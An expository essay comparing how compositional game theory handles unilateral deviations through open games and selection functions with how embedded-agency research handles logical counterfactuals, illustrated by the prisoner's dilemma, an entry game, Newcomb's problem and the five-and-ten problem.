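# Unilateral deviations in compositional game theory and logical counterfactuals for deterministic agents

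## Games, programs and the question about unchosen actions

A unilateral deviation is a change in one player's strategy while all other strategies stay fixed. Game theorists test a strategy by comparing what the player gets from it with what the player would get from each alternative. This test is also central to compositional game theory, a younger branch that builds large games by joining small ones. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a logically false statement were true, such as "if this program output 10, its owner would get ten dollars" when the program's code makes it output 5. Such claims matter to researchers who try to specify a program that chooses well among its own possible outputs. The two ideas come from different literatures, but both concern what would have happened if an agent had done something that it did not do. One can usually look up the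 answer in a game, but there may be nowhere to look it up for a program that is part of the world it reasons about.

### The equilibrium test

In a game, each player's result depends on what all the players do. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) describes a finite game by a set of players, a finite set of pure strategies for each player and a payoff function for each player. A pure strategy specifies a move for every situation the player might face, so in a one-round game it is a single move. The payoff function assigns a number to every combination of strategies, including combinations that nobody will ever play. Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each pure strategy. The payoff is then an expected payoff.

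Write s for a list of strategies, one per player, and pᵢ(s) for player i's payoff from that list. Nash used (s; rᵢ) for the list that results when player i switches to the strategy rᵢ and everybody else stays put. This small piece of notation is the unilateral deviation. The list s is an equilibrium point, or in today's language a Nash equilibrium, if

pᵢ(s) ≥ pᵢ(s; rᵢ) for every player i and every strategy rᵢ open to that player.

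In other words, no player gains by deviating alone. A year earlier, Nash (1950) had expressed the same idea differently in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*. One list of strategies "counters" another if each strategy in the first does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the second, and an equilibrium is a list that counters itself. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. Checking a proposed equilibrium requires testing only pure deviations, because a mixed strategy's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from its pure strategies and cannot exceed the best of them.

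The prisoner's dilemma is small enough to check by hand. Two prisoners sit in separate cells, and each can stay silent (cooperate with the other prisoner) or confess (defect). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners. Any payoffs will do so long as defecting alone beats mutual cooperation, which beats mutual defection, which beats cooperating alone. With 5, 3, 1 and 0 the table looks like this, Row's payoff first:

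| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the bottom right cell, both players defect and each gets 1. Row's only pure deviation is to cooperate while Column still defects, which moves the outcome up one cell and gives Row 0 instead of 1. Column's deviation moves the outcome one cell to the left and gives Column 0 instead of 1. Neither player gains by deviating alone, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium.

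The other three cells are not equilibria. From mutual cooperation, defecting increases Row's payoff from 3 to 5. Where only one player cooperates, that player can get 1 instead of 0 by defecting. There is no mixed equilibrium either, because defection gives a higher payoff than cooperation whatever the other player does, so neither player would cooperate with positive probability in equilibrium.

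Both players prefer the top left cell to the bottom right one. A unilateral deviation can't move them between these cells because both players would have to change strategy at once. The equilibrium test therefore never compares the payoffs 1 and 3.

The check only required reading a cell of the table, which gave 0 as the answer to "What would Row have got by cooperating?" Column's defection stayed in place because the person doing the check kept to the right-hand column. Nobody had to explain how Row, who may have very settled habits, might have come to cooperate. *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) turns this procedure into a function. With the other players' strategies fixed, the function assigns a result to each potential deviation of the player in question. If Column defects, Row's function sends "cooperate" to 0 and "defect" to 1. Selection functions and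 open games, which are components of the theory, take functions of this kind as input.

### When the player is a program

Now suppose Row is a deterministic agent, that is, a program whose code and input together fix its output. It reads the payoff table, compares the two rows and prints "defect". An outsider can still learn what cooperation would have brought by replacing this program with one that prints "cooperate" and reading off the payoff. Each program has its own run and output, so the outsider never supposes that the original program prints "cooperate".

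The check becomes difficult when the program has to do it itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen. He is outside the game and can choose the presses that give the best result. Emmy lives inside the environment she wants to improve. She has no such function, and the action she will take is itself a fact about that environment.

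Emmy is an embedded agent, which means it is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant list four traits of such agents: they lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same kind of parts as everything around them. These traits are related. For example, an environment much larger than the agent may contain a second copy of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's output channel is.

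The contrast shows up in the notation. Alexei's problem is to find the action a that makes f(a) largest. For Emmy's, Demski and Garrabrant write the agent as a program A() and the universe as a program U() that contains the agent's computation. U() takes no argument, so it is a single number, the utility that in fact results, and not a function of the action. Suppose that A() returns "defect" and U() returns 1. A function that gives 1 for "defect" and 0 for "cooperate" fits this result, but so does one that gives 1 for "defect" and 100 for "cooperate". The universe program may well contain a passage that makes one of these functions the natural choice, but somebody has to find that passage and justify using it.

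A program's access to its own source code can also cause problems. If the program can deduce that it will defect, it can refute the statement "I cooperate", and in ordinary logic a refuted statement implies everything. "If I cooperate, I get 0" and "if I cooperate, I get 100" are then both true. Demski and Garrabrant show with the five-and-ten problem, a choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, that a sensible-looking program can go wrong in this way and take the five.

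They also suggest why the puzzle looks so easy from outside. Anyone who states a decision problem and then tries different agents in it has already divided the world into an agent and a remainder with a hole where the agent fits. They think making this division is most of the work. The agent itself cannot observe where the division lies.

### What "could have done otherwise" might mean

Much confusion about deterministic agents comes from the word "could", as when a program playing as Row has printed "defect" and someone asks whether it could have cooperated.

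If the question is about the table, the answer is trivially yes, because the table has a row of payoffs for cooperation regardless of how the program works. The equilibrium test needs only the payoffs in the table.

The question may instead be about physics. The program ran on a chip, and the chip's state a moment earlier led, by the laws of nature, to the printed word "defect". If those laws are deterministic, the chip could have printed "cooperate" only if the laws had failed at some point or the past had been different. Still, one can coherently describe a transistor malfunctioning, the chip printing "cooperate", and later events following from that.

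Some stories about how an agent came to take an unchosen action can mislead it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and could take the right-hand one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Going right would then come with insanity and many other misfortunes. An agent that keeps left for this reason has made a mistake, because the misfortunes come from the damage and are not evidence about the right-hand path.

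Finally, the question may be about the program as a mathematical object. Its text and input determine its output, just as the rules of arithmetic determine the sum of 7 and 5. If a transistor malfunctions and the chip prints "cooperate", the program's output on that input is still "defect", because the chip has failed to run the program. The claim that the same program outputs "cooperate" on the same input is a contradiction, so no change in the laws of nature or in the past would make it true. Demski and Garrabrant call reasoning from such a supposition counterlogical and point out that most existing accounts of counterfactuals do not cover it.

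### Newcomb's problem

Nobody has to choose among these readings in the prisoner's dilemma, because nothing in the table ties Column's move to Row's. Newcomb's problem, which William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first analyzed in print in 1969, does contain such a tie. The version here uses the numbers from Di Lavore and Román (2023), *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*. An agent faces a transparent box containing 1 and an opaque box. It may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing). A very accurate predictor has already put 1000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and has left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

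| | Predicted to one-box | Predicted to two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 1000 | 0 |
| Agent two-boxes | 1001 | 1 |

Read down either column and two-boxing is better by 1. Read along the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the prediction is correct, and one-boxing brings 1000 while two-boxing brings 1. The comparison within a column is the unilateral deviation test again, with the prediction in the place of the other player's strategy. (The predictor has no payoffs of its own, so this is a decision problem and not a game in Nash's sense.)

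If the predictor is a good judge of character, the two remaining cells, with payoffs 1001 and 0, represent its occasional mistakes. But if the agent is deterministic and the predictor runs the agent's program without error on the same input, each of these cells requires one program to give two different outputs for the same input, which is a contradiction. The table still gives definite payoffs for these cells, and the column comparison uses them.

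### Boxes and wires

Several theories that deal with such cases use string diagrams, which *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (Piedeleu and Zanasi, 2023) presents as both pictures and formal syntax. A box stands for a process, and a wire for what passes into or out of it. Two boxes joined end to end run in sequence, with the output of one as the input of the next, and two boxes side by side run in parallel. Stretching a wire or sliding a box along it doesn't change the meaning, because only the connections matter, including the order in which wires attach to a box. In many of these diagrams a wire can also fork, which copies what it carries, or end, which discards it. Di Lavore and Román remark that tossing a coin twice is not the same as tossing it once and copying the result. Ordinary formulas hide this difference, but the two procedures have different diagrams.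 A box is deterministic if running it twice on the same input is equivalent to running it once and copying the output. Lorenz and Tull (2023), in *Causal models in string diagrams*, draw their diagrams from bottom to top, while Ghani and colleagues draw games from left to right, with some wires running backwards to carry payoffs to the players.

Drawing Newcomb's problem in this style takes three boxes. The agent's box produces the action, the predictor's box produces the prediction, and wires from both lead to a third box that returns the number in the table. Theorists disagree about what should connect the agent's box to the predictor's, and about how one may change the drawing to represent an action the agent does not take.

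In compositional game theory, an unchosen action is another input to a function that the modeller has written down. Researchers on logical counterfactuals hold that a deterministic program's other actions are impossible, and they look for a way of reasoning about impossible suppositions that still leads to sensible advice. Causal decision theorists treat the alternative as an intervention, which in a diagram like Lorenz and Tull's means replacing the box that produces the action and leaving the other boxes alone. Evidential decision theorists, whose view Di Lavore and Román formalise, treat it as a supposed observation and hold that the agent should take the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Others compare whole programs or policies instead of single actions, as in updateless decision theory, which Demski and Garrabrant describe as doing whatever one's earlier self would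 have committed to.

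## Open games: an alternative is another input to a given function

To test an equilibrium, a game theorist holds the other players' strategies fixed. The rules then give a function from the remaining player's moves to results, and the theorist considers an unchosen move by evaluating that function at a different input. This doesn't require supposing that the player acted out of character, just as computing the square of 7 after the square of 5 doesn't require supposing that 5 equals 7.

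The test applies in the same way to a person, a company or a deterministic program, because it uses the player's ranking of results and ignores the process that led to the move. People who disagree about whether the player "could" have moved differently can still agree on whether a list of strategies is an equilibrium. Because one function represents everything outside the player, a modeller can test a piece of a large game separately from the rest, as compositional game theory requires, so long as the function is right.

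### Selection functions

Suppose a player picks a move from a set X, and a result in a set R follows. In *Higher-Order Game Theory*, Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015) call any function k from X to R a game context for that player. It sums up the rules and the other players' choices from the player's point of view. In their example, three judges vote for contestant A or B under majority rule. If judge 1 votes A and judge 3 votes B, judge 2 decides the contest, so the context sends A to A and B to B. If judges 1 and 3 both vote A, it sends both of judge 2's votes to A. Under majority rule, judge 2 never faces a context that swaps the two contestants, but would under minority rule.

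A selection function takes a context and returns the set of moves that the player finds acceptable in it:

δ : (X → R) → subsets of X

The standard example is argmax, which applies when results are numbers:

argmax(k) = the set of all x in X such that k(x) ≥ k(x′) for every x′ in X

In the prisoner's dilemma, Row's context when Column defects is k(cooperate) = 0 and k(defect) = 1, so argmax(k) contains only "defect". The set contains several moves if they tie for the highest payoff. It can also be empty. For example, if X is the set of whole numbers and k(x) = x, no move is best.

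Players need not maximise anything. A judge who only wants to have voted for the winner has a selection function that returns the votes for candidates who would win, in the given context, if the judge voted for them. Hedges and Oliva's group also consider functions that return acceptable results instead of acceptable moves. For example, max returns the largest result, while argmax returns the moves that achieve it. Both versions lead to the same equilibria for maximisers, but in general the version with moves is stricter.

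A selection function has to give an answer for every context, including contexts that never arise in the game at hand. Hedges (2016), in the doctoral thesis *Towards compositional game theory*, makes this a slogan: to know an agent is to know "her preferred moves in every context". The context is an input to the player, and one can run a deterministic program on any input, so these answers don't contradict the player's code, even though they may look like a large number of counterfactual claims about the player. The unchosen moves are inputs to the context k, so nobody has to suppose that the player, given one context, returns a move other than the one it does return.

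### Higher-order games and the deviation operator

A higher-order game is a game whose players are selection functions. In the simultaneous version, which Ghani and colleagues use as a stepping stone to open games, each player i has a set of moves Xᵢ and a selection function δᵢ. An outcome function q sends every combination of moves to a result in R. Write σ for a list of strategies and σ[i ↦ x] for the same list with player i switched to x, which is Nash's (s; rᵢ) in other symbols. A list σ′ is a best response to σ if, for every player i,

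σ′ᵢ ∈ δᵢ(k), where k(x) = q(σ[i ↦ x]).

The function k, player i's context, gives the result of each move player i could make while everyone else plays as in σ. Each entry of σ′ therefore has to be acceptable against σ, but the entries need not be acceptable against one another. A selection equilibrium is a list that is a best response to itself. If results are lists of payoffs and each player maximises its own payoff, the selection equilibria are exactly the pure-strategy Nash equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only best response to each of the four lists, so it is the only selection equilibrium.

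When players move in turn and see what came before, a strategy is a function from earlier moves to a move. Ghani and colleagues then use a unilateral deviation operator Uᵢ(x, σ), which gives the full sequence of moves that results when player i plays x and everybody else follows σ. One builds the sequence step by step. Players before i move as σ prescribes, player i plays x, and each later player applies its strategy to the moves made so far, including x. With two players,

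U₁(x, σ) = (x, σ₂(x)) and U₂(y, σ) = (σ₁, y).

In the formula for U₁, player 2's strategy σ₂ stays the same when player 1 deviates. Player 2's move may well change, because σ₂ now has a different input. Likewise, a seller considering a higher price should hold fixed the customer's rule for deciding whether to buy, not the purchase itself.

Player i's context in the sequential game is x ↦ q(Uᵢ(x, σ)). The equilibrium condition requires player i's actual move to be acceptable in that context, but it does not constrain what player i's strategy prescribes after moves that nobody makes.

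### What an open game contains

An open game is a piece of a game with loose ends. Ghani and colleagues write its type as (X, S) → (Y, R). The players in the piece observe something in X and produce a move in Y. Later events then return a result in R to them, and the piece passes a result in S back to whatever came before it. In a string diagram, the wires for X and Y run forwards and the wires for R and S run backwards. The game itself consists of:

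- a set Σ of strategies, where one strategy covers all players in the piece
- a play function P, where P(σ, x) is the move that strategy σ makes after observing x
- a coplay function C, where C(σ, x, r) is the result passed back when the piece itself receives r
- an equilibrium function E, where E(x, k) is the set of strategies that are in equilibrium in the context (x, k).

The original definition uses a best-response relation instead of E. E(x, k) is the set of strategies that are best responses to themselves. *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* (Ghani, Kupke and colleagues, 2017) uses E directly.

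Coplay is the least familiar part. Ghani, Hedges and their co-authors explain it with someone who gives money to a friend and asks for a bottle of champagne. The friend sees the money, deals with a shop and hands over a bottle. What the buyer gets depends on the shop, but it arrives by way of the friend, and the friend's coplay function describes this last step. Their name for a value in S is "coutility", the utility that a game returns to its environment. Nothing travels back in time along the backward wires, which carry future values that players reason about when they choose. (Some later versions send a whole payoff function along these wires instead of a single payoff.)

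The context supplies a history x, which the piece observes, and a continuation k : Y → R, which gives the result of every move that the piece might make. The word "continuation" comes from programming, where it means the rest of a computation after the current step. Hedges's thesis uses it for payoff functions, payoff tables, and situations in which other players still have choices to make.

The smallest interesting open game is a single decision by a player who maximises. Its strategies are all functions from X to Y, its play function applies the strategy to the observation, and it passes nothing back. Its equilibrium condition is

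σ ∈ E(x, k) exactly when σ(x) ∈ argmax(k).

The strategy σ has a value for every observation in X, but this condition examines only its value at x.

Some open games have no players. A payoff table, for instance, becomes a box with exactly one strategy, which is in equilibrium in every context. This convention ensures that a list of strategies fails to be an equilibrium only if somebody would gain by deviating. A wire that bends round at the right-hand edge of the diagram carries the payoffs from the table back to the players. Wires can bend only in this direction, which makes the diagrams less flexible than they look.

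### How joining games builds each player's function

Suppose that game G₁ comes first and game G₂ follows, and write P₁, C₁, E₁ and P₂, C₂, E₂ for their functions. A strategy for the joined game is a pair (σ₁, σ₂). To play it in state x, one runs G₁ and feeds its move into G₂. The pair is in equilibrium in the context (x, k) exactly when

σ₁ ∈ E₁(x, k′) and σ₂ ∈ E₂(P₁(σ₁, x), k),

where k′(y) = C₂(σ₂, y, k(P₂(σ₂, y))).

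The condition on σ₂ uses the original continuation k because G₂ comes last. The history of G₂ is P₁(σ₁, x), the move that G₁ actually produces under σ₁.

In the condition on σ₁, the history is still x. But k is defined on the moves of G₂, and this condition requires a function defined on the moves of G₁. The formula for k′ builds that function from k. If G₁ makes the move y, then G₂ responds with P₂(σ₂, y), k gives the result of that response, and C₂ turns the result into what G₂ passes back to G₁.

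So the first player's continuation contains the second player's strategy. If σ₂ changes, G₁'s continuation changes even though the rules stay the same. Hedges's thesis gives this as the reason for defining equilibrium relative to every continuation and not just one payoff function chosen in advance. Joining games produces new continuations, and each game's equilibria must already be defined for them.

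Parallel play uses the same idea without the passing back. The two games have separate histories x₁ and x₂, and k sends a pair of moves to a pair of results. The pair (σ₁, σ₂) is in equilibrium exactly when σ₁ ∈ E₁(x₁, k₁) and σ₂ ∈ E₂(x₂, k₂), where

k₁(y₁) = the first part of k(y₁, P₂(σ₂, x₂)),

k₂(y₂) = the second part of k(P₁(σ₁, x₁), y₂).

In the prisoner's dilemma the players have nothing to observe, so each strategy is a move. If Column's strategy is to defect, then k₁ sends "cooperate" to 0 and "defect" to 1. This is the same function as Row's context in the higher-order game, and here the formula computes it from Column's strategy and the table.

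*Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) defines the Nash product, a version for selection functions. The Nash product of δ₁ and δ₂ accepts a pair of moves (x, y) if δ₁ accepts x with y held fixed and δ₂ accepts y with x held fixed. When both selection functions are argmax, the accepted pairs are the Nash equilibria. The Nash product of two argmaxes is not the same as a joint argmax. If the two prisoners maximised their total payoff as one agent, they would both cooperate.

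What counts as a unilateral deviation depends on how the modeller groups decisions into players. Capucci and colleagues compare two small game trees in which every decision is between left and right. In the first tree, three players make one decision each, two of them always receive equal payoffs, and it is an equilibrium for all three to go left. In the second, a single player makes two of the three decisions, and going left everywhere is no longer an equilibrium, because this player can do better by switching both decisions to the right at once. The two players with equal payoffs in the first tree cannot do this, because neither controls the other's decision. Capucci and colleagues attach the selection functions only after the decisions have been grouped. If a player cannot tell two positions in the tree apart, the player chooses one move and the diagram copies it to both positions.

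These constructions agree with classical game theory where the two overlap. Ghani and colleagues show that decisions in parallel have the same best responses as an ordinary simultaneous game, and that a chain of decisions matches a sequential game in which everyone sees all earlier moves. Capucci and colleagues show that Nash equilibria also match for game trees in general, including trees in which players lack information. These results concern pure strategies, and Bayesian open games add chance and beliefs.

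### An entry game with an empty threat

An entry game shows what the sequential formula tests and what it leaves untested. A firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter a market or stay out. A second firm, the incumbent, sees this decision and can either accommodate the entrant or fight a price war. The payoffs, with the entrant's first, are:

- (0, 2) if the entrant stays out
- (1, 1) if it enters and the incumbent accommodates
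- (−1, −1) if it enters and the incumbent fights.

In the simple sequential games of Ghani and colleagues, every player has the same moves available whatever happened before. So the incumbent also "replies" when the entrant stays out, but this reply has no effect and the payoffs are (0, 2) either way. The second stage outputs both firms' moves, and its coplay function passes the entrant's payoff back to the entrant. The formula for k′ then becomes

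k′(y) = the entrant's payoff when it plays y and the incumbent replies with σ₂(y).

If the entrant's strategy is "stay out" and the incumbent's is "fight if entered", then k′(out) = 0 for the entrant. The value of k′(enter) depends on the incumbent's reply to entry, which is to fight, so it is −1. Staying out is better, so the entrant has no profitable deviation.

The entrant stays out, so the incumbent's history is "out". Both replies to that history give the incumbent 2, so whatever its strategy prescribes is a best reply. The entrant's choice is also a best reply, so the pair is an equilibrium.

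Yet the incumbent's threat is empty. If the entrant did enter, the incumbent would get −1 by fighting and 1 by accommodating. The test doesn't compare these payoffs, because it evaluates the incumbent's choice only at "out". The entrant stays out because of the incumbent's reply to entry, which the test takes from the incumbent's strategy and uses only to compute the entrant's payoff.

The same calculation for all four combinations gives:

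| Entrant | Incumbent, if entered | k′(out) | k′(enter) | Entrant passes | History at which the incumbent is tested | Incumbent passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out | Fight | 0 | −1 | Yes | Out | Yes |
| Out | Accommodate | 0 | 1 | No | Out | Yes |
| Enter | Accommodate | 0 | 1 | Yes | Enter | Yes |
| Enter | Fight | 0 | −1 | No | Enter | No |

There are two equilibria. The open game reproduces classical game theory faithfully here, since Nash's own test also accepts both.

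### How later work removes the empty threat

Game theorists usually rule out such threats by requiring subgame perfection, which means the strategies must form an equilibrium in every subgame, including subgames that play never reaches. In the entry game, the part after entry is a subgame with one player, and fighting is not optimal there, so the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is "enter" and "accommodate if entered".

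Hedges's thesis presents Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva's method for computing such a solution in higher-order games. For each possible first move x, the second player's selection function picks a reply b(x). The first player's selection function then picks a move given the context x ↦ q(x, b(x)). In the entry game, the incumbent's reply b(enter) is to accommodate, so the entrant compares 0 with 1 and enters. Unlike the Nash test, this method requires the reply to every move to come from the incumbent's own selection function.

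Open games need something extra, and one option is to change the rule for sequential composition. In their 2017 paper, Ghani and colleagues require σ₂ to be in equilibrium at P₁(σ, x) for every strategy σ of the first game, not only the one it uses. The incumbent's strategy must then be in equilibrium after "enter" too, which rules out the threat.

But a rule of this kind fits badly with parallel play. Suppose two towns each have an entry game, and payoffs may depend on events in both towns. If a modeller builds each town's game first and then places the two side by side, the test of town A's incumbent covers both moves of its own entrant but takes the actual play in town B as given. If the modeller instead places the two entrants side by side, does the same with the two incumbents, and then joins the stages, the test also covers moves in town B that nobody makes. The second order gives a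 stricter test, although the string diagram is the same. Hedges (2017), in *Morphisms of open games*, reports that an attempt in the thesis to put subgame perfection into the composition rule did not combine properly with parallel play, and so did not support string diagrams.

Ghani, Kupke and their co-authors also define an operator that acts on a single game. From a set A and a game H it makes a game A → H, whose strategies f assign a strategy of H to each element of A. Such an f is an equilibrium only if, for every a in A, the strategy f(a) is in equilibrium in H with the continuation k(a, ·). Suppose A contains "out" and "enter" and H is the incumbent's decision. Then an f with f(enter) = fight is not an equilibrium, even when the entrant stays out, because fighting gives the incumbent −1 and accommodating gives 1. The paper uses this operator to build infinitely repeated games, in which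 the strategy for each later round must include a response to everything that could have happened before.

Hedges's 2017 solution keeps the composition rule and distinguishes equilibria by whether they split across the stages of a game. A strategy together with a continuation is a "state" of an open game if the strategy is in equilibrium for that continuation at every history. Nothing precedes the whole entry game, so it has only one history and both of its equilibria are states. The incumbent's stage has two histories, and "fight if entered" is not in equilibrium at "enter". The equilibrium with the threat is therefore a state of the whole game that does not split into states of the two stages. For finite sequential games with a different player at each step, Hedges proves that the subgame perfect equilibria are exactly the states that split into states of the stages.

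This approach lets the modeller draw the game first and decide later how strict a test to apply. Hedges tries it on a larger entry game in which both firms choose between fighting and accommodating after entry. In that game's one subgame perfect equilibrium, the entrant enters, both firms accommodate, and the entrant gets 3. In two other equilibria, the entrant stays out and the incumbent would fight. Even in those, the entrant's strategy must specify what the entrant would do after entering.

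### Why the function must cover every move

All of these tests use the values of k at moves that nobody makes. Deciding whether a move belongs to argmax(k) means comparing its value with that of every other move, so k must have a value at each one. This in turn requires strategies to specify moves at positions that are never reached. Even when the entrant stays out, the incumbent's strategy must contain a reply to entry, because otherwise the entrant's function k′ has no value at "enter". Capucci and colleagues note that players in a game tree choose moves even at positions that their own earlier choices rule out, because these moves are needed to "counterfactually evaluate equilibria".

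The theory seems to assume the very facts about unchosen actions that are puzzling, which is reasonable for a modeller outside the game. The rules of an auction specify who wins and what they pay for every combination of bids, not just the bids that were made. If another player is a deterministic program, the modeller can run it. Suppose the incumbent is a program that reads the entrant's move and prints a reply. In the actual game it reads "out". The modeller can run it again on "enter" and see it print "fight". Its output on "enter" is as much a fact about the program as its output on "out". This check doesn't involve the entrant's own program, if it has one.

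The modeller is outside the game, as Demski and Garrabrant's Alexei is outside his video game. An open game takes the player's move as an argument because the modeller defined it that way. The modeller can still get a value wrong. An economist who has never seen a price war has to estimate what one would cost, and a bad estimate could make the wrong strategies look stable. But this is ordinary uncertainty about a number, and asking what a price war would cost involves no contradiction.

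The modeller's method works only if someone can put in the alternative move by hand and the other players respond to the move itself, not to the program that produced it. If the incumbent reads the entrant's source code, putting in "enter" no longer determines how the incumbent would reply. The theory also assumes that the players know the function, which Hedges's thesis counts among the most fundamental principles of game theory. Open games use the function once a player has it, but they don't explain how a player inside the game could work it out from its own code and the code of its surroundings.

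### Approximate equilibria

Under the test so far, a move fails if any other move would gain even a millionth of a dollar more. Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, relaxes this test for cases where the data are uncertain or an exact solution would take too much computation. Traditionally, a move passes a relaxed test if no other move would improve the payoff under k by more than ε. In Ghani's version, a move passes if it is exactly optimal for some function k* that differs from k by at most ε at every move.

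For maximisers, the two tests differ only in how they measure the error. Ghani proves that a move that passes the new test at ε passes the traditional one at 2ε and that, if there are finitely many moves, a move that passes the traditional test at ε also passes the new one at ε. The prisoner's dilemma shows where the factor of two comes from. Against a defector, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation therefore passes the traditional test only when ε is at least 1, but it passes Ghani's test when ε is one half, because k* can raise the payoff of cooperating and lower the payoff of defecting so that both equal one half.

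As before, a deviation is another input to a function that covers every move. But the modeller can now accept a choice by supposing a small error in the payoff of a move that the player did not make. In the entry game, staying out against an incumbent that would accommodate yields 1 less than entering. This choice is accepted at ε = ½, because the two moves have equal payoffs if k* lowers the payoff of entering by ½ and raises that of staying out by ½.

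With parallel play and finitely many moves, a pair of strategies passes the approximate test in the joint game exactly when each strategy passes in its own part. Ghani had not expected this. The proof works because a single table can contain both players' adjustments. Row's adjustment changes Row's payoffs in the column that Column has chosen, and Column's changes Column's payoffs in the row that Row has chosen.

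For sequential play, Ghani proves only that an approximate equilibrium of the joined game gives an approximate equilibrium of each stage, provided that the coplay functions do not magnify differences in the payoffs they pass back. Ghani thinks the converse is unlikely to be provable, and an example shows that it fails. Suppose the second stage pays the first player 1 for going left and 0 for going right, whatever happens afterwards. When the first stage is tested on its own, going right is an approximate equilibrium at ε = ½. In the joined game, only the final continuation k may vary, and changing k does not affect these payments, so going right fails however large ε is.

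## Logical counterfactuals: a deterministic program's other actions are impossible

An embedded agent is not given a continuation k that it could evaluate at an unchosen move. At best it has descriptions of itself and its surroundings, and if the agent and its surroundings are both deterministic, these descriptions fix one action and one result. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* how to construct a world "in which a deterministic part of the environment does something it doesn't".

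The obvious procedure for making a good decision is to list the available actions, work out how much utility each would bring, and take the best. The second step requires a claim about what every action would lead to, including those that the program's code rules out. Soares and Fallenstein accept that no machine could run an ideal version of this procedure. They still want to define the best decision, because they think that people who can't define it in theory are probably not ready to approximate it in practice.

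Demski and Garrabrant are interested in an agent that knows its own action because the rest of its problem is so easy. The agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum of money, yet it is still unclear what it means to ask what "would happen" if it took the other sum. They add that they aren't worried about future machines deducing their own actions and getting stuck.

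The standard philosophical theories of counterfactuals, by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, don't help much. Roughly, they count a counterfactual as true if its conclusion holds in the possible worlds most like ours where its supposition is true. No possible world makes a contradiction true, so every counterpossible (a counterfactual with an impossible supposition) is trivially true. Philosophers still argue about whether to accept this result, and *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) contributes to the debate.

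In practice, people distinguish good counterpossibles from bad ones. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use the example of P = NP, the claim that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. We can describe how internet encryption would fail if P = NP, and the description would seem just as sound after a proof that P ≠ NP.

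### Two programs and two banknotes

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write it as two programs. The universe U() runs the agent and returns what the agent took:

- if A() = 10, return 10
- if A() = 5, return 5.

The agent A() knows both programs' code, including its own. It reasons in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. It spends a long but limited time looking for proofs of statements of the form

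"if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y",

where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though taking the five brings 5 and taking the ten brings 10. This is surprising because the design looks sensible, and one would expect the search for a proof in favor of the five to fail.

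The reason is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. Take any statement P. If PA can prove "if PA proves P, then P is true", then PA can prove P itself. So PA can prove that its proofs of a statement can be trusted only if it can prove the statement, which is surprising because trusting PA's proofs seems harmless. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If P is a contradiction, proving "if PA proves P, then P is true" amounts to PA proving its own consistency, and PA would then prove a contradiction.

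In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose PA has a proof of P that is short enough for the agent's search to reach.
2. The agent then returns 5, because P has x = 5 and y = 0. (If the search reaches a different proof with x greater than y first, the agent still returns 5.)
3. The universe returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The agent does not return 10, so the second half has a false "if" part and is also true. Hence P is true.
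4. Steps 1 to 3 rely only on the two programs' code, so PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves "if P has a proof, then P is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
6. The agent finds this proof and takes the five.

The argument has a gap between steps 1 and 5 because Löb's original theorem doesn't limit the length of a proof, but the agent's search does. Following Critch (2019), *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a bounded version of the theorem that guarantees a proof within the limit once the limit is large enough. The paper applies this version to a program that cooperates with its copy if it can prove that the copy cooperates. That proof is also self-fulfilling, but it leads to mutual cooperation, which is a desirable result.

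The agent's reasoning is valid, because it doesn't take the ten, and in ordinary logic anything follows from the false statement "I take the ten". Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a spurious proof, and they use "spurious counterfactual" for the wider problem. This problem can also arise without proofs, when an agent rates an action as bad, avoids it for that reason, and so may never get the feedback that would correct the rating. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the agent finds the spurious proof only if it searches for long enough.

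### What depends on the order of the search

The argument favors the five over the ten because the agent's code looks for a proof in favor of the five and otherwise takes the ten. Demski gave this explanation when a reader of *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), an online post on the same material, asked why one couldn't equally prove "if I take the ten, I get 10, and if I take the five, I get 0". If the two bills were swapped in the code, the same reasoning would make the agent take the ten.

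The mirror-image argument fails at step 2. The agent returns 5 if it finds a proof in favor of the five, but it returns 10 only if it finds no such proof. If PA is consistent, a proof in favor of the ten rules out a proof in favor of the five, but PA can't prove its own consistency.

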